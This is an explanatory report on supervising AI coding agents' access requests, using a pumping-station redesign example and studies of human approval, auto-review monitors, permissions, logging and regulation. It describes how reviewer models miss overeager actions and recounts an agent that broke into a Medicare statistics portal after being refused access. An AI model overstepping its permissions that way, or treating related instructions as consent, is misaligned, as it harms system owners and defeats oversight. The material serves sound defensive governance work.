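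Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

### Independent studies of human approval

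Independent researchers have found higher catch rates, though participants still approved many actions they should have refused. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 proposed actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of these.

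In another group, a reviewer model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven overreaching actions, but participants approved those seven 46% of the time, so referring an overreaching action to a person did not reliably stop it.

Among participants who decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked for a call. Only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. A call to the airport seems helpful and carries little risk, and at the pumping station, an email to a former colleague could easily look the same. The call was only one scripted action, so it doesn't establish how people judge contact with outsiders in general.

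An approval prompt may leave out information that matters to the decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The tool and the recipient are permitted, but the file contains the full invoice data.

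They gave 80 volunteers 12 such requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed four groups of 20 different amounts of information:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
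| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from the extra information. It is uncertain whether the last display was better than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

These catch rates, from 45% to 76%, are far above the 13.6% rate among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that bad requests were common in both independent studies (7 of 18 in one and half in the other), whereas Anthropic planted a single dangerous command in each session. Someone who has just refused a bad request has reason to keep looking for others. The tasks and prompt wording also differed, so the studies can't show how much of the gap is due to the frequency of bad requests.

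In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% of 203 developers said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The most common type was access to the internet, external services or connected tools, at 36%. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Of these developers, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

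Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than others for six of the seven types of action. The sample wasn't representative and the answers were self-reported, but they are a reason not to assume that engineers who work on pumps will read prompts more closely.

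### How auto mode decides

Reviewer models now make many of these decisions by default. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

As Anthropic described it in March, auto mode handles an action in these steps:

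1. Reading and searching files needs no review, because it changes nothing.
2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can check and undo them through version control.
3. Other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results the tools returned.
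4. The model gives a single yes-or-no answer, with an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs.
5. If it blocks the action, it gets the same material again and reasons through the case before making a final decision.

In the last step, the model works out what the action would really do. It compares that with more than 20 rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company. Then it checks the exceptions and whether the user authorised the action.

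Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the model judges what the agent did and not how well it argued. But this also means the model can't always tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, for instance, the model can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

The second look greatly reduces false alarms. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the first answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%. But the second look also raised the miss rate on real overeager actions from 6.6% to 17%.

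That 17% is about nine misses among 52 actions that employees had refused or someone had later flagged. With so few cases, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had correctly identified the danger but treated a related instruction as consent. For example, a user who says to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the model's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

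In the pumping-station case, the model might likewise take an instruction to "find out why the software waits 90 seconds" as permission to email people outside the company.

### How Auto-review decides

Codex's Auto-review runs only when the agent asks to do something its sandbox forbids, such as connecting to a blocked network address. A second Codex agent then gets the exact request and a shortened record of the session. According to OpenAI, the record typically includes the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls with their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. It weighs what the user wanted, the surrounding system, the security policy and the likely effects, then approves or denies the request and gives a reason.

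*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720, each of which would have interrupted someone under manual approval, went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

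The reviewer therefore approved 99% of the actions it reviewed, an even higher share than Claude Code's users approve. An inattentive reviewer could have the same approval rate as a good one, so a better test is how many bad actions the reviewer stops. In OpenAI's tests, it denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, though synthetic cases may be easier or harder than real ones. OpenAI says that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security or protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

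### Clear and unclear permission

A reviewer model has to judge whether an action is permitted as well as whether it looks dangerous. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested this by keeping the action the same and changing the permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while an employee's authority is valid and forbidden after that authority is withdrawn. A reviewer that always approved or always refused would get half the cases wrong.

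Two of eight reviewer set-ups judged all 160 test cases correctly, which fits Pochampally's finding that models do well when the rules are explicit. The other six made mistakes, and one of them allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden actions.

Jing and colleagues also warn against treating every blocked action as a sound refusal. When one small model had to answer in a structured format, it produced no usable decision in about three-quarters of cases. The system blocked all of those actions, which made it look very safe.

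Adding another reviewer doesn't always improve decisions. On 1,215 requests taken from public access-control examples, the best single model made one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Requiring a second model to agree removed the wrong approval but added 171 wrong refusals.

In other cases, the permission is clear but the effect of the action isn't. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) notes that the same command to clear out and rebuild a project can be harmless in one folder and destructive in another. Reviewers that judged only the command's text blocked both dangerous and harmless uses. Predicting the effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the effects reduced both. A company can run a build command on a copy of the project to see what it deletes, but it can't test an email to a retired engineer this way.

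### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 tool calls and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. With auto mode's March figures, a 17% miss rate and 0.4% false alarms, the results would be:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 dangerous calls | 83 | 17 |
| 99,900 harmless calls | about 400 | about 99,500 |

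About five out of six blocked calls would be harmless. If every blocked call went to a person, they would soon expect false alarms, and approval fatigue would return. Auto mode avoids much of this by sending the refusal back to the agent, which often finds another way.

The number of misses is also uncertain. It could be anywhere from 9 to 30, rather than 17, across the interval from 9% to 30%. If 1 call in 100 were dangerous, the same reviewer would catch 830 dangerous calls, miss 170 and still raise about 400 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. A company therefore can't judge a reviewer by how often its alarms are false without knowing how common dangerous calls are.

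### What asking is worth with these approvers

The measured catch rates can also go into the earlier example, in which an action has a 70% chance of being worth +10 and a 30% chance of being worth −20. If *g* is the share of good actions the approver allows and *b* the share of bad ones, asking is worth

0.7 × 10*g* − 0.3 × 20*b* = 7*g* − 6*b*

Acting without asking is worth 1.

| Approver | Good actions allowed | Bad actions allowed | Value of asking |
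|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 100% (assumed) | 86.4% | 1.8 |
| Volunteers shown a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 91.7% | 55.0% | 3.1 |
| Participants who decided on every action (Yan) | 94.1% | 40.4% | 4.2 |
| Volunteers shown the consequence (Hossain and colleagues) | 85.8% | 24.2% | 4.6 |
| Anthropic's reviewer model | 100% (assumed) | 11.0% | 6.3 |
| Perfect approver | 100% | 0% | 7 |

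Before counting the supervisor's time, asking the testers is only slightly better than not asking. After 50 prompts, when they block about 5% of dangerous commands, asking is worth 1.3. Subtracting the earlier penalty of 0.5 for the supervisor's time leaves 0.8, so the agent would do better to act without asking. Asking the reviewer model is worth nearly as much as asking a perfect approver.

The rates come from different tasks, so small differences between rows mean little. The reviewer model's figure comes from tests on clearly dangerous commands, and the model may do much worse when the harm depends on facts outside the session.

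### Predicting the user's answer

Predicting the user's answers is another way to reduce the number of prompts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about sharing data, such as whether a travel tool could have their passport details. In five of the questions, the assistant asked for data the task didn't need.

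The researchers then built a system that gives a language model some of a user's past answers and combines the model's prediction with similar users' answers. It matched users' decisions 85.1% of the time. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* reports that the test covered more than 7,000 decisions. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system answered only when confident, but fell to 66.9% when it had no past answers from the user.

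Accuracy here means agreement with the user, and users make mistakes. When participants wrongly believed the assistant needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learned from those answers would learn the same mistake. If a tired user approves 97% of prompts, a system that predicted that user perfectly would approve the same prompts more quickly.

Prediction works best for choices that a person makes often and consistently, such as whether a music app may see their listening history. The lead engineer has probably never decided whether an agent may write to a competitor's employee, so the predictor would have no past answers to learn from. The closest available figure is the 66.9% accuracy without past answers, but it is for decisions about sharing data with software tools and may not apply to contacting people.

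### Approving a rare request about people

The pumping-station request is more like a plan than a command, because it describes in ordinary language what the agent wants to do over the next four weeks and is still easy to change. Plans share these features, which may be why Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections probably mean "do it another way", so the 39% suggests that people read plans but doesn't measure how many dangerous ones they stop.

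A person is a better choice than a reviewer model for the initial decision. The lead engineer has only one request to consider, so fatigue is hardly a problem. The engineer also knows things about the contacts that aren't in the project files. A reviewer model's main advantage is steady attention across thousands of actions, which matters little for a single request. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

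But the lead engineer doesn't yet know enough to give real approval, because the agent hasn't said what it would write or which files it would attach. The display that did best in the study by Hossain and colleagues suggests adding the company's confidentiality rules, the exact message and its recipient, and a sentence on the consequence, such as "This message would tell a competitor's employee that the company is redesigning the station." The lead engineer could then check that sentence against the message.

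The lead engineer also has to be able to refuse, which is fairly easy here because the agent can keep the 90-second delay and continue with the rest of the design. A single decision is not enough to judge whether the lead engineer sometimes refuses. The approval is a formality if nothing would change the answer, so one substitute is to decide beforehand what would change it, such as learning that the competitor is bidding for the same contract.

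If the lead engineer had to approve each message later, and the agent wrote to each of the three contacts five times a week, the engineer would have 60 messages to approve in four weeks. That is more than the testers handled before their detection rate fell: after 50 prompts, they caught only about 5% of dangerous commands. Messages spread over a month may be less tiring, though, than prompts in a single session.

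A reviewer model is better suited to that repetitive work. It could check every recipient and attachment against what the lead engineer had allowed. Claude Code's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company. A reviewer model would be less reliable at judging a message that asked a polite question and had no attachment, because the harm might depend on a bid that nobody had mentioned in the session.

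## Who may grant the access and who answers for it

The lead engineer is well placed to judge the request but doesn't have the authority to grant all of it. Emailing the three former colleagues would use the company's network, the client's information, and the time and knowledge of people who now report to someone else.

### Whose consent the request needs

The company doesn't own the pumping station. It works for a client, who probably supplied the drawings and logs under a contract that limits who may see them. At least five parties therefore have something to decide:

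| Party | What it can agree to | What it cannot agree to |
|---|---|---|
| Lead engineer | That the redesign needs the answer and the agent may seek it | Disclosure of the client's information, or anything on a contact's behalf |
| Security team | A route from the sandbox to the mail service, with limits | Whether the project needs the answer |
| Client | Disclosure of facts about its own station | Use of the company's network |
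| The contacts | Giving their own time and sharing what is theirs to share | Disclosure of an employer's secrets |
| Organisations to which the contacts owe confidentiality | Release of their own information | Release of the client's information |

In the take-grant model, a party can pass on only the rights it holds. Consent has the same limit, so the lead engineer can get the company's network opened but can't waive a competitor's right to keep its secrets.

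Suppose the lead engineer approves the email to the engineer at the competitor, and she replies that her employer uses a 40-second delay. The approval let the message through, but it didn't entitle her to disclose that figure or the company to use it. The figure would now be in the agent's context, in its logs and perhaps in its next draft of the code. If the competitor complained, the company might have to show that it hadn't based its new delay on her reply, which would be hard if the agent had read the reply before choosing the delay. A filter on outgoing mail would not help, because the figure would be in the incoming reply.

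The retired engineer is a much easier case. He may still owe confidentiality to whoever employed him when he wrote the code, but if that was the company, it can release him from the duty. Someone can ask him to spend an afternoon on an old restart rule, and he is free to decline.

The contractor's agent can't consent to anything. It can reply if its settings allow, but a reply wouldn't mean that anyone at the contractor had agreed to share the records. By replying, the agent would use its owner's permissions to serve an outsider, as Hardy's compiler did. The person to ask is whoever manages the work at the contractor.

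### Separation of duties

Separation of duties applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule to people's jobs. In an accounts department, for example, the person who orders goods doesn't also approve the payment. The rule guards against fraud, but it also helps when everyone is honest, because people with different jobs notice different things.

Codex separates the worker from the reviewer because, according to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Keeping that decision separate also makes it easier to test and improve.

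A lead engineer with four weeks left is under some of the same pressure as the agent. The security team has no such deadline, but it may be too cautious, since people will blame it for a leak but not for a late pump. So it makes sense for the lead engineer to decide whether the project needs the answer, and for the security team to decide whether and how a message can leave safely.

Microsoft also applies the rule to the agent's own permissions. Its guidance for companies that run agents recommends different roles or tools for reading and for making changes, and an extra approval for high-impact actions such as deleting or exporting data. Emailing a drawing to an outsider is a kind of export, so the agent's permission to read every drawing shouldn't include permission to send one.

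Extra approvers take time, and each may assume that another has checked. A second approver can also block many more good requests than bad ones, as Jing and colleagues found with reviewer models. Splitting approval works best when each approver answers a different question. A short question to the retired engineer about his own code might need only a quick yes from the lead engineer and the security team. A message to the competitor's employee would also need the client's consent, and she might need her employer's consent before answering.

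### An identity, an owner and a record

After an incident, a company needs to find out who allowed what. Microsoft warns that logs often record which tool an agent called but not who authorised the call or whether it was within the agent's intended scope. Often this happens because nobody decided whether the agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mix of the two.

Suppose the company lets the agent send mail from the lead engineer's account. The retired engineer would think a person had written to him, and the mail server would record the agent's messages as the lead engineer's. The company also couldn't shut the agent out without locking out the lead engineer. A separate account for the agent avoids these problems. But if several agents shared that account, the company couldn't tell which one had written a message or stop one without stopping the rest.

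An agent's identity helps people find the person responsible for it, but doesn't make the agent itself responsible. Microsoft therefore recommends that every agent have a named owner, who handles approvals and incidents, and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. The identity can last for the whole project, while any extra permission expires when the work that needed it is finished.

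Microsoft also lists what a log should record. For one email in the pumping-station case, the entry might look like this:

| What the log records | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which agent acted | The pumping-station agent, from its own account |
| On whose behalf | The lead engineer |
| Role and scope in force | May send to one approved address |
| What it did, and to what | Sent a question about the 90-second delay to the retired engineer, with no attachment |
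| When | Date and time |
| Linking number | Connects the agent's tool call to the mail server's own log |

An approval record should also include who approved the request and what information they saw. People judge requests badly from a short description, so "approved by the lead engineer" means little unless the record includes the message the engineer read.

Standing rules weaken records of who approved an action. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed Codex to run any command beginning with "python" outside its sandbox. A Python command can do almost anything the user can do, so the person recorded in the log would have approved the action without seeing it.

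### The comparison with an employee

A human engineer on the project might phone the retired engineer without asking anyone, and nobody would call it a governance problem. It seems odd to make an equally competent and careful agent ask, but whether the comparison holds depends on several differences between them.

Personal liability makes employees careful even when nobody is watching, because someone who gives away a client's drawings can lose their job and may face a lawsuit. An AI agent has no job, savings or professional licence to lose, so the consequences fall on the company and on whoever approved the access.

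The employee has signed an employment contract and often a confidentiality agreement. The company can copy the same terms into the agent's instructions, but the agent hasn't promised anything. If the agent ignored those terms, the client could pursue only the company.

An engineer who pesters or misleads an old colleague also damages their own reputation. The next call will be harder, and others in a small profession will hear about it. But the agent's assignment ends in four weeks, so if it annoyed the retired engineer, he would hold it against the company, and perhaps against the next human who called him.

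Of the differences between AI agents and employees, the one with the least precedent is that an agent can be copied. An engineer who misreads a confidentiality clause gets one phone call wrong, but if the company runs the same model on 50 projects and the model misreads a standard clause, all 50 agents may make the same mistake in the same week. Having one agent check another would not help much, because the checker would probably misread the clause in the same way.

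An agent's speed makes such errors harder to stop. Someone on the phone can hear an awkward pause and change the subject, and a manager can cancel a call planned for tomorrow. An agent can write to all three contacts within seconds of getting access and, as in AI Village, can send hundreds of emails before anyone steps in.

Finally, the retired engineer would decide how frank to be based on who he thought was contacting him. On the phone, he would recognise a former colleague's voice. If he got an email from the company's address, he might assume that a person had written it. Even if the email was labelled as coming from an AI system, he might not realise that his reply would stay in logs that strangers could read, and being willing to chat with an old friend doesn't mean he has agreed to that.

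Some differences between an agent and a human employee favour the agent. Its messages leave a complete record, whereas a phone call usually leaves none. The company can test the agent on thousands of invented requests before it writes to a real person, and can withdraw its access in a moment. Human employees are also an imperfect standard, since they gossip, forget what they signed and sometimes take files when they leave.

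Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI should aim for a future in which people can trust agents like Codex with the same permissions as employees. They add, "We do not live in that future today," although a footnote says that this "far future" may come as soon as late 2026. They also make a good practical argument against restricting agents too tightly, which is that frustrated users turn the sandbox off altogether or write rules like the one about Python. Engineers may also stop asking for approval if every small question has to go through three departments.

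Giving the agent the same permissions as a human engineer would settle only part of the pumping-station case, however. A trusted engineer could phone the retired colleague, and an equally trusted agent might reasonably write to him. But the engineer would have no right to extract a competitor's secrets or take a contractor's records without permission. Those limits come from other people's rights, so they would remain even if the agent's judgement were perfect.

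### Widening access on a good record

Employers often give a new recruit narrow duties and widen them as the recruit proves reliable. A company could do the same with an agent, adding permissions after a certain number of requests without an incident. How much such a record proves depends mostly on its length.

Suppose the agent mishandles a fraction *p* of its requests, and each request is independent of the others. The chance of *n* requests in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

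(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence.

| Requests without an incident | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures per day still possible at 1,000 requests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 50 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

A clean record of 300 requests is compatible with ten failures a day at the higher volume of 1,000 requests a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 requests are too few to show that. Bringing the upper limit down to one failure a year at that volume would take about 1.1 million clean requests, or three years without an incident.

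The calculation also assumes that conditions stay the same. A new version of the model, a new tool or a new kind of recipient starts a new record. The pumping-station agent may have edited files without error for two weeks, but it has no record of sending email to anyone outside. Even if it sent 60 such messages without error over the remaining four weeks, the upper limit on its error rate would still be about 5%, or one message in 20.

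It is also doubtful that the requests are independent. Three hundred nearly identical requests test the agent's judgement little more than a handful would, and an error shared by all copies of the agent may stay hidden until a particular clause or phrase triggers it in every copy. The 1% upper limit on the failure rate also assumes that reviewers notice every failure. If they catch only half, 300 requests without a known incident put the limit at 2%.

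An agent's record is still useful. Simulated requests can lengthen it quickly if they resemble real ones, and a single serious failure can be reason enough to narrow access. Microsoft suggests reviewing regularly what each agent may do, and requiring a new approval whenever its work changes materially. It describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role and later wants it to fix the problems it finds. Because redesigning the role would take time, the team grants more access than it intended. The team can do this without checking the agent's record.

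### What official texts ask for

The most detailed international guidance on dividing these duties is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which more than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew up after a meeting in May. It has a companion report on managing the risks of agents, with ten principles. For least privilege, it divides the work as follows:

| Who | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Agent developers | Tie permissions to the current task, rule some actions out entirely, and check tool access before each use |
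| Deployers (organisations that put the agent to work) | Fit the limits to their own setting and decide which actions need fresh authorisation |
| Cloud platforms | Provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks |

The engineering company is the deployer, so under this scheme it decides that writing to outsiders needs fresh authorisation. It can't leave that decision to whoever built the agent. The report also recommends credentials that expire and that the agent cannot hand to anyone else.

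Under the report, whoever runs the software that coordinates a group of agents is responsible for keeping a coherent record across organisations. In the pumping-station case, the company would run one agent and the contractor the other, with nothing coordinating them, so the two firms would have to agree on who keeps the joint record.

The Singapore Consensus is a scientific agreement with no legal force, and its companion report describes its findings as exploratory. National guidance is similar. Under Singapore's framework for agents, organisations should limit each agent's tools and extend identity management to agents to establish who is accountable for each one. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a voluntary framework that calls for explicit decisions on whether to deploy an AI system. NIST's cybersecurity centre is working on how to identify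 agents and authorise what they do. China's industry ministry has recommended running agents without administrator privileges. Several national cyber agencies have jointly published advice on adopting agents carefully, and Australia's has also issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations* (ASD's ACSC), with advice on reducing those risks.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but much of it may not apply to this case. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system, which includes understanding its limits, resisting the tendency to rely on it too much, and overriding or stopping it. Under the 2026 amendments known as the Omnibus, the duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The listed uses include safety components in the water supply. An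 agent that helps write control software doesn't run the pumps, so it is not obviously such a component, and the company would need legal advice before assuming that it is or isn't one.

Article 50 is more directly relevant to the email because it requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, whether or not the system is high-risk. Within the EU, letting the retired engineer believe a human had written the message could therefore be a legal problem as well as rude. But telling him that an AI system wrote it doesn't give him a say in whether the agent should have his address, nor does it release the competitor's engineer from her duties to her employer.

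### Late notice in the Medicare case

People outside the company have no part in approving the agent's access, and they may learn of a problem only if the company tells them. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows what happens when they find out late.

While testing an experimental internal model, OpenAI asked it how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent had trouble finding the answer. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to reach non-public data at another health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance system. It got in by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page.

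As Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports, the portal had refused the agent some of the information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Nobody had granted this access or received a request for it. The dates below are Australian:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
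| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the flaw exists | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI didn't know about the incident for the first 54 days, so a count of known failures during that time would have been zero. It then knew for 29 days before Services Australia did. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed this gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

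During the 83-day delay, Services Australia could not repair a flaw its staff had not heard of, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, has said attackers now exploit a newly detected flaw within about ten hours. Even if that figure is much too low, 83 days is a long time to leave a system's owner uninformed. The forensic investigation also started late, about three months after the events it had to reconstruct.

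OpenAI added to the delay by sending the notice to an address for security tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity staff checked that address daily, and nearly 36 hours passed before they saw the email. The Australian government caused some of the later delay, as the news took another week to reach the Prime Minister's office.

An early notice marked as provisional would have let Services Australia start work while OpenAI went on checking. Checking facts before raising an alarm can keep a vague or mistaken warning from wasting the recipient's time, but the extra weeks did not produce a reliable account. OpenAI's email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. By late September, Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) was reporting OpenAI's statement that the agent had accessed internal files, credentials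 and aggregate statistics.

OpenAI came to accept this view. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologised for the access and for its response. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company would have given notice within days.

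OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the breach's impact relatively minor. Much of the anger was about the delay. The government set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and in November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that officials are to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but that the recommendations don't yet impose any. HeadTopics reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

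The pumping-station agent's case is very different because it stopped at its boundary and asked. But the client would depend on the company as much as Services Australia depended on OpenAI. If the agent sent a drawing to the wrong person, the client would have to be told before it could ask for the drawing back, warn the station's operators or check what else had leaked. So before any message goes out, the agent's named owner needs to know whom to call at the client and at each contact's organisation.

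## How a supervisor should respond to the request

The lead engineer can get the agent most of the help it needs without giving it email, and can answer differently for each of the three contacts. This leaves options between opening a mailbox for the rest of the project and refusing outright. A sensible order is to question the agent, compare the possible answers, and then write out the terms of each yes or no.

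### Questions for the agent

The lead engineer could ask the agent five questions, and the answers in this case might be:

| Question | Plausible answer |
|---|---|
| What do you need to know? | Whether the 90-second delay protects the motor, the pipe or both |
| Who can tell you, and why that person? | The retired engineer, who wrote the rule. The other two worked on the project and might remember something |
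| What would you disclose? | The station's name, the present delay and the fact that the company is redesigning the software |
| What have you tried? | Searching the code, drawings, test records and logs, but not reading the motor manual or estimating how long the water takes to settle |
| What happens without help? | The delay stays at 90 seconds as an adjustable setting, and the rest of the design continues |

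For the question about disclosure, the lead engineer should ask for a draft of the message, because volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw the exact details.

The lead engineer also needs to check what the agent says. Anthropic found that its reviewer model did worse on overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results. An agent might argue, for instance, that a step is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier. A supervisor needs to hear the agent's reasons to judge a request, but can compare them with the log. If the agent says it searched the test records, its tool calls will show whether it opened them.

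A supervisor can easily forget to ask what the agent would do without help. If the agent couldn't finish the task, it is better to learn that in the second week than in the sixth.

### Six answers, from narrowest to widest

1. **Refuse.** The agent continues with what it has.
2. **Supply documents.** Someone copies the motor manual or other records into the sandbox.
3. **Have a person ask.** The lead engineer phones the retired engineer and puts his reply in the sandbox.
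4. **Allow one reviewed message.** The agent sends one email to one person, after someone has read it.
5. **Open a time-limited channel.** The agent and one contact can correspond for two weeks.
6. **Open general access.** The agent can email anyone until the project ends.

Having a person ask is the widest answer that still leaves the agent unable to send anything out. To compare the answers, the lead engineer can estimate the value of each one:

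value = *pB* − *whL* − *c*

Here *p* is how much the answer raises the chance of learning the reason for the delay, compared with refusing, and *B* is the value of knowing the reason. *h* is the chance of harm, and *L* is the size of that harm. The weight *w* is larger when the harm is harder to undo, and *c* is the staff time required.

Reversibility carries weight because the lead engineer can refuse today and agree tomorrow, but can't recall a sent email. All these estimates are guesses, and the company has a chance to correct a wrong one only if the answer was reversible.

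Every number in the next table is invented. *B* and *L* are both 100, so the harm would be as large as the benefit of the knowledge. The weight is 1 if the company could undo the harm and 3 if it couldn't. In the rows for a person, a message and a channel, the contact is the retired engineer.

| Answer | Added chance of learning the reason | Chance of harm | Weight | Staff time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
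| Refuse | 0% | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |
| Supply documents | 20% | 1% | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| Have a person ask | 70% | 1% | 3 | 8 | 59 |
| One reviewed message | 70% | 2% | 3 | 10 | 54 |
| Two-week channel | 80% | 10% | 3 | 12 | 38 |
| General access | 85% | 40% | 3 | 5 | −40 |

General access is the most likely to produce the answer, but it is still worse than refusing because leaks are given extra weight for being harder to undo than other mistakes. Without that extra weight, general access would be worth +40, and a supervisor who considered only "yes" and "no" would grant it. With these numbers, refusing is better whenever the weight on leaks is above 2.

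The gap between having a person ask and allowing one message is too small to mean much. If the lead engineer couldn't relay a technical question well, and the chance of a useful answer fell from 70% to 60%, having the engineer ask would be worth 49, less than allowing the message.

The lead engineer can also copy in the manual first and phone only if that fails. This gives a 76% chance of learning the reason, if the two sources fail independently. The expected harm and staff time come to about 15 units, so this plan is worth 61, slightly more than phoning straight away.

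### Three contacts, three answers

The same calculation gives very different results for one reviewed message to each contact. As before, the 30% is the chance that the competitor's engineer would show the message to her design staff, and the other numbers are invented.

| Contact | Added chance of learning the reason | Chance of harm | Value of one message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired engineer | 70% | 2% | 54 |
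| Engineer at the competitor | 10% | 30% | −90 |
| Contractor's agent | 5% | 10% | −35 |

The lead engineer should phone the retired engineer first and allow a message only if the call leaves a question that a message could settle. A call also makes it easy for the retired engineer to decline.

The engineer at the competitor should not get a message. Reviewing the wording wouldn't help much, because any question would reveal the redesign. Asking her would be worth that only if she were almost certain to know the answer.

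The supervisor would do better to ask the contractor's manager for the records of the earlier stage and give them to the contractor's agent. The chance of success is just as small, but asking takes only a few minutes. The records might also confirm or contradict what the retired engineer remembers.

### What a yes should specify

Suppose the retired engineer says on the phone that the delay lets the water settle, but that he can't remember whether it applies to one pump or to both. He offers to look at the lines of code that contain the rule. The agent knows those lines better than the lead engineer does, so one reviewed message now makes sense, if the client agrees to show him the code. The grant could read as follows:

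| Term | What this grant allows |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The retired engineer's address, with no copies to anyone else |
| Content | The text the lead engineer has read, with 12 lines of the old code |
| Purpose | To learn whether the delay applies to one pump or both |
| Expiry | When the message has gone, or on Friday at 5 p.m. if it hasn't |
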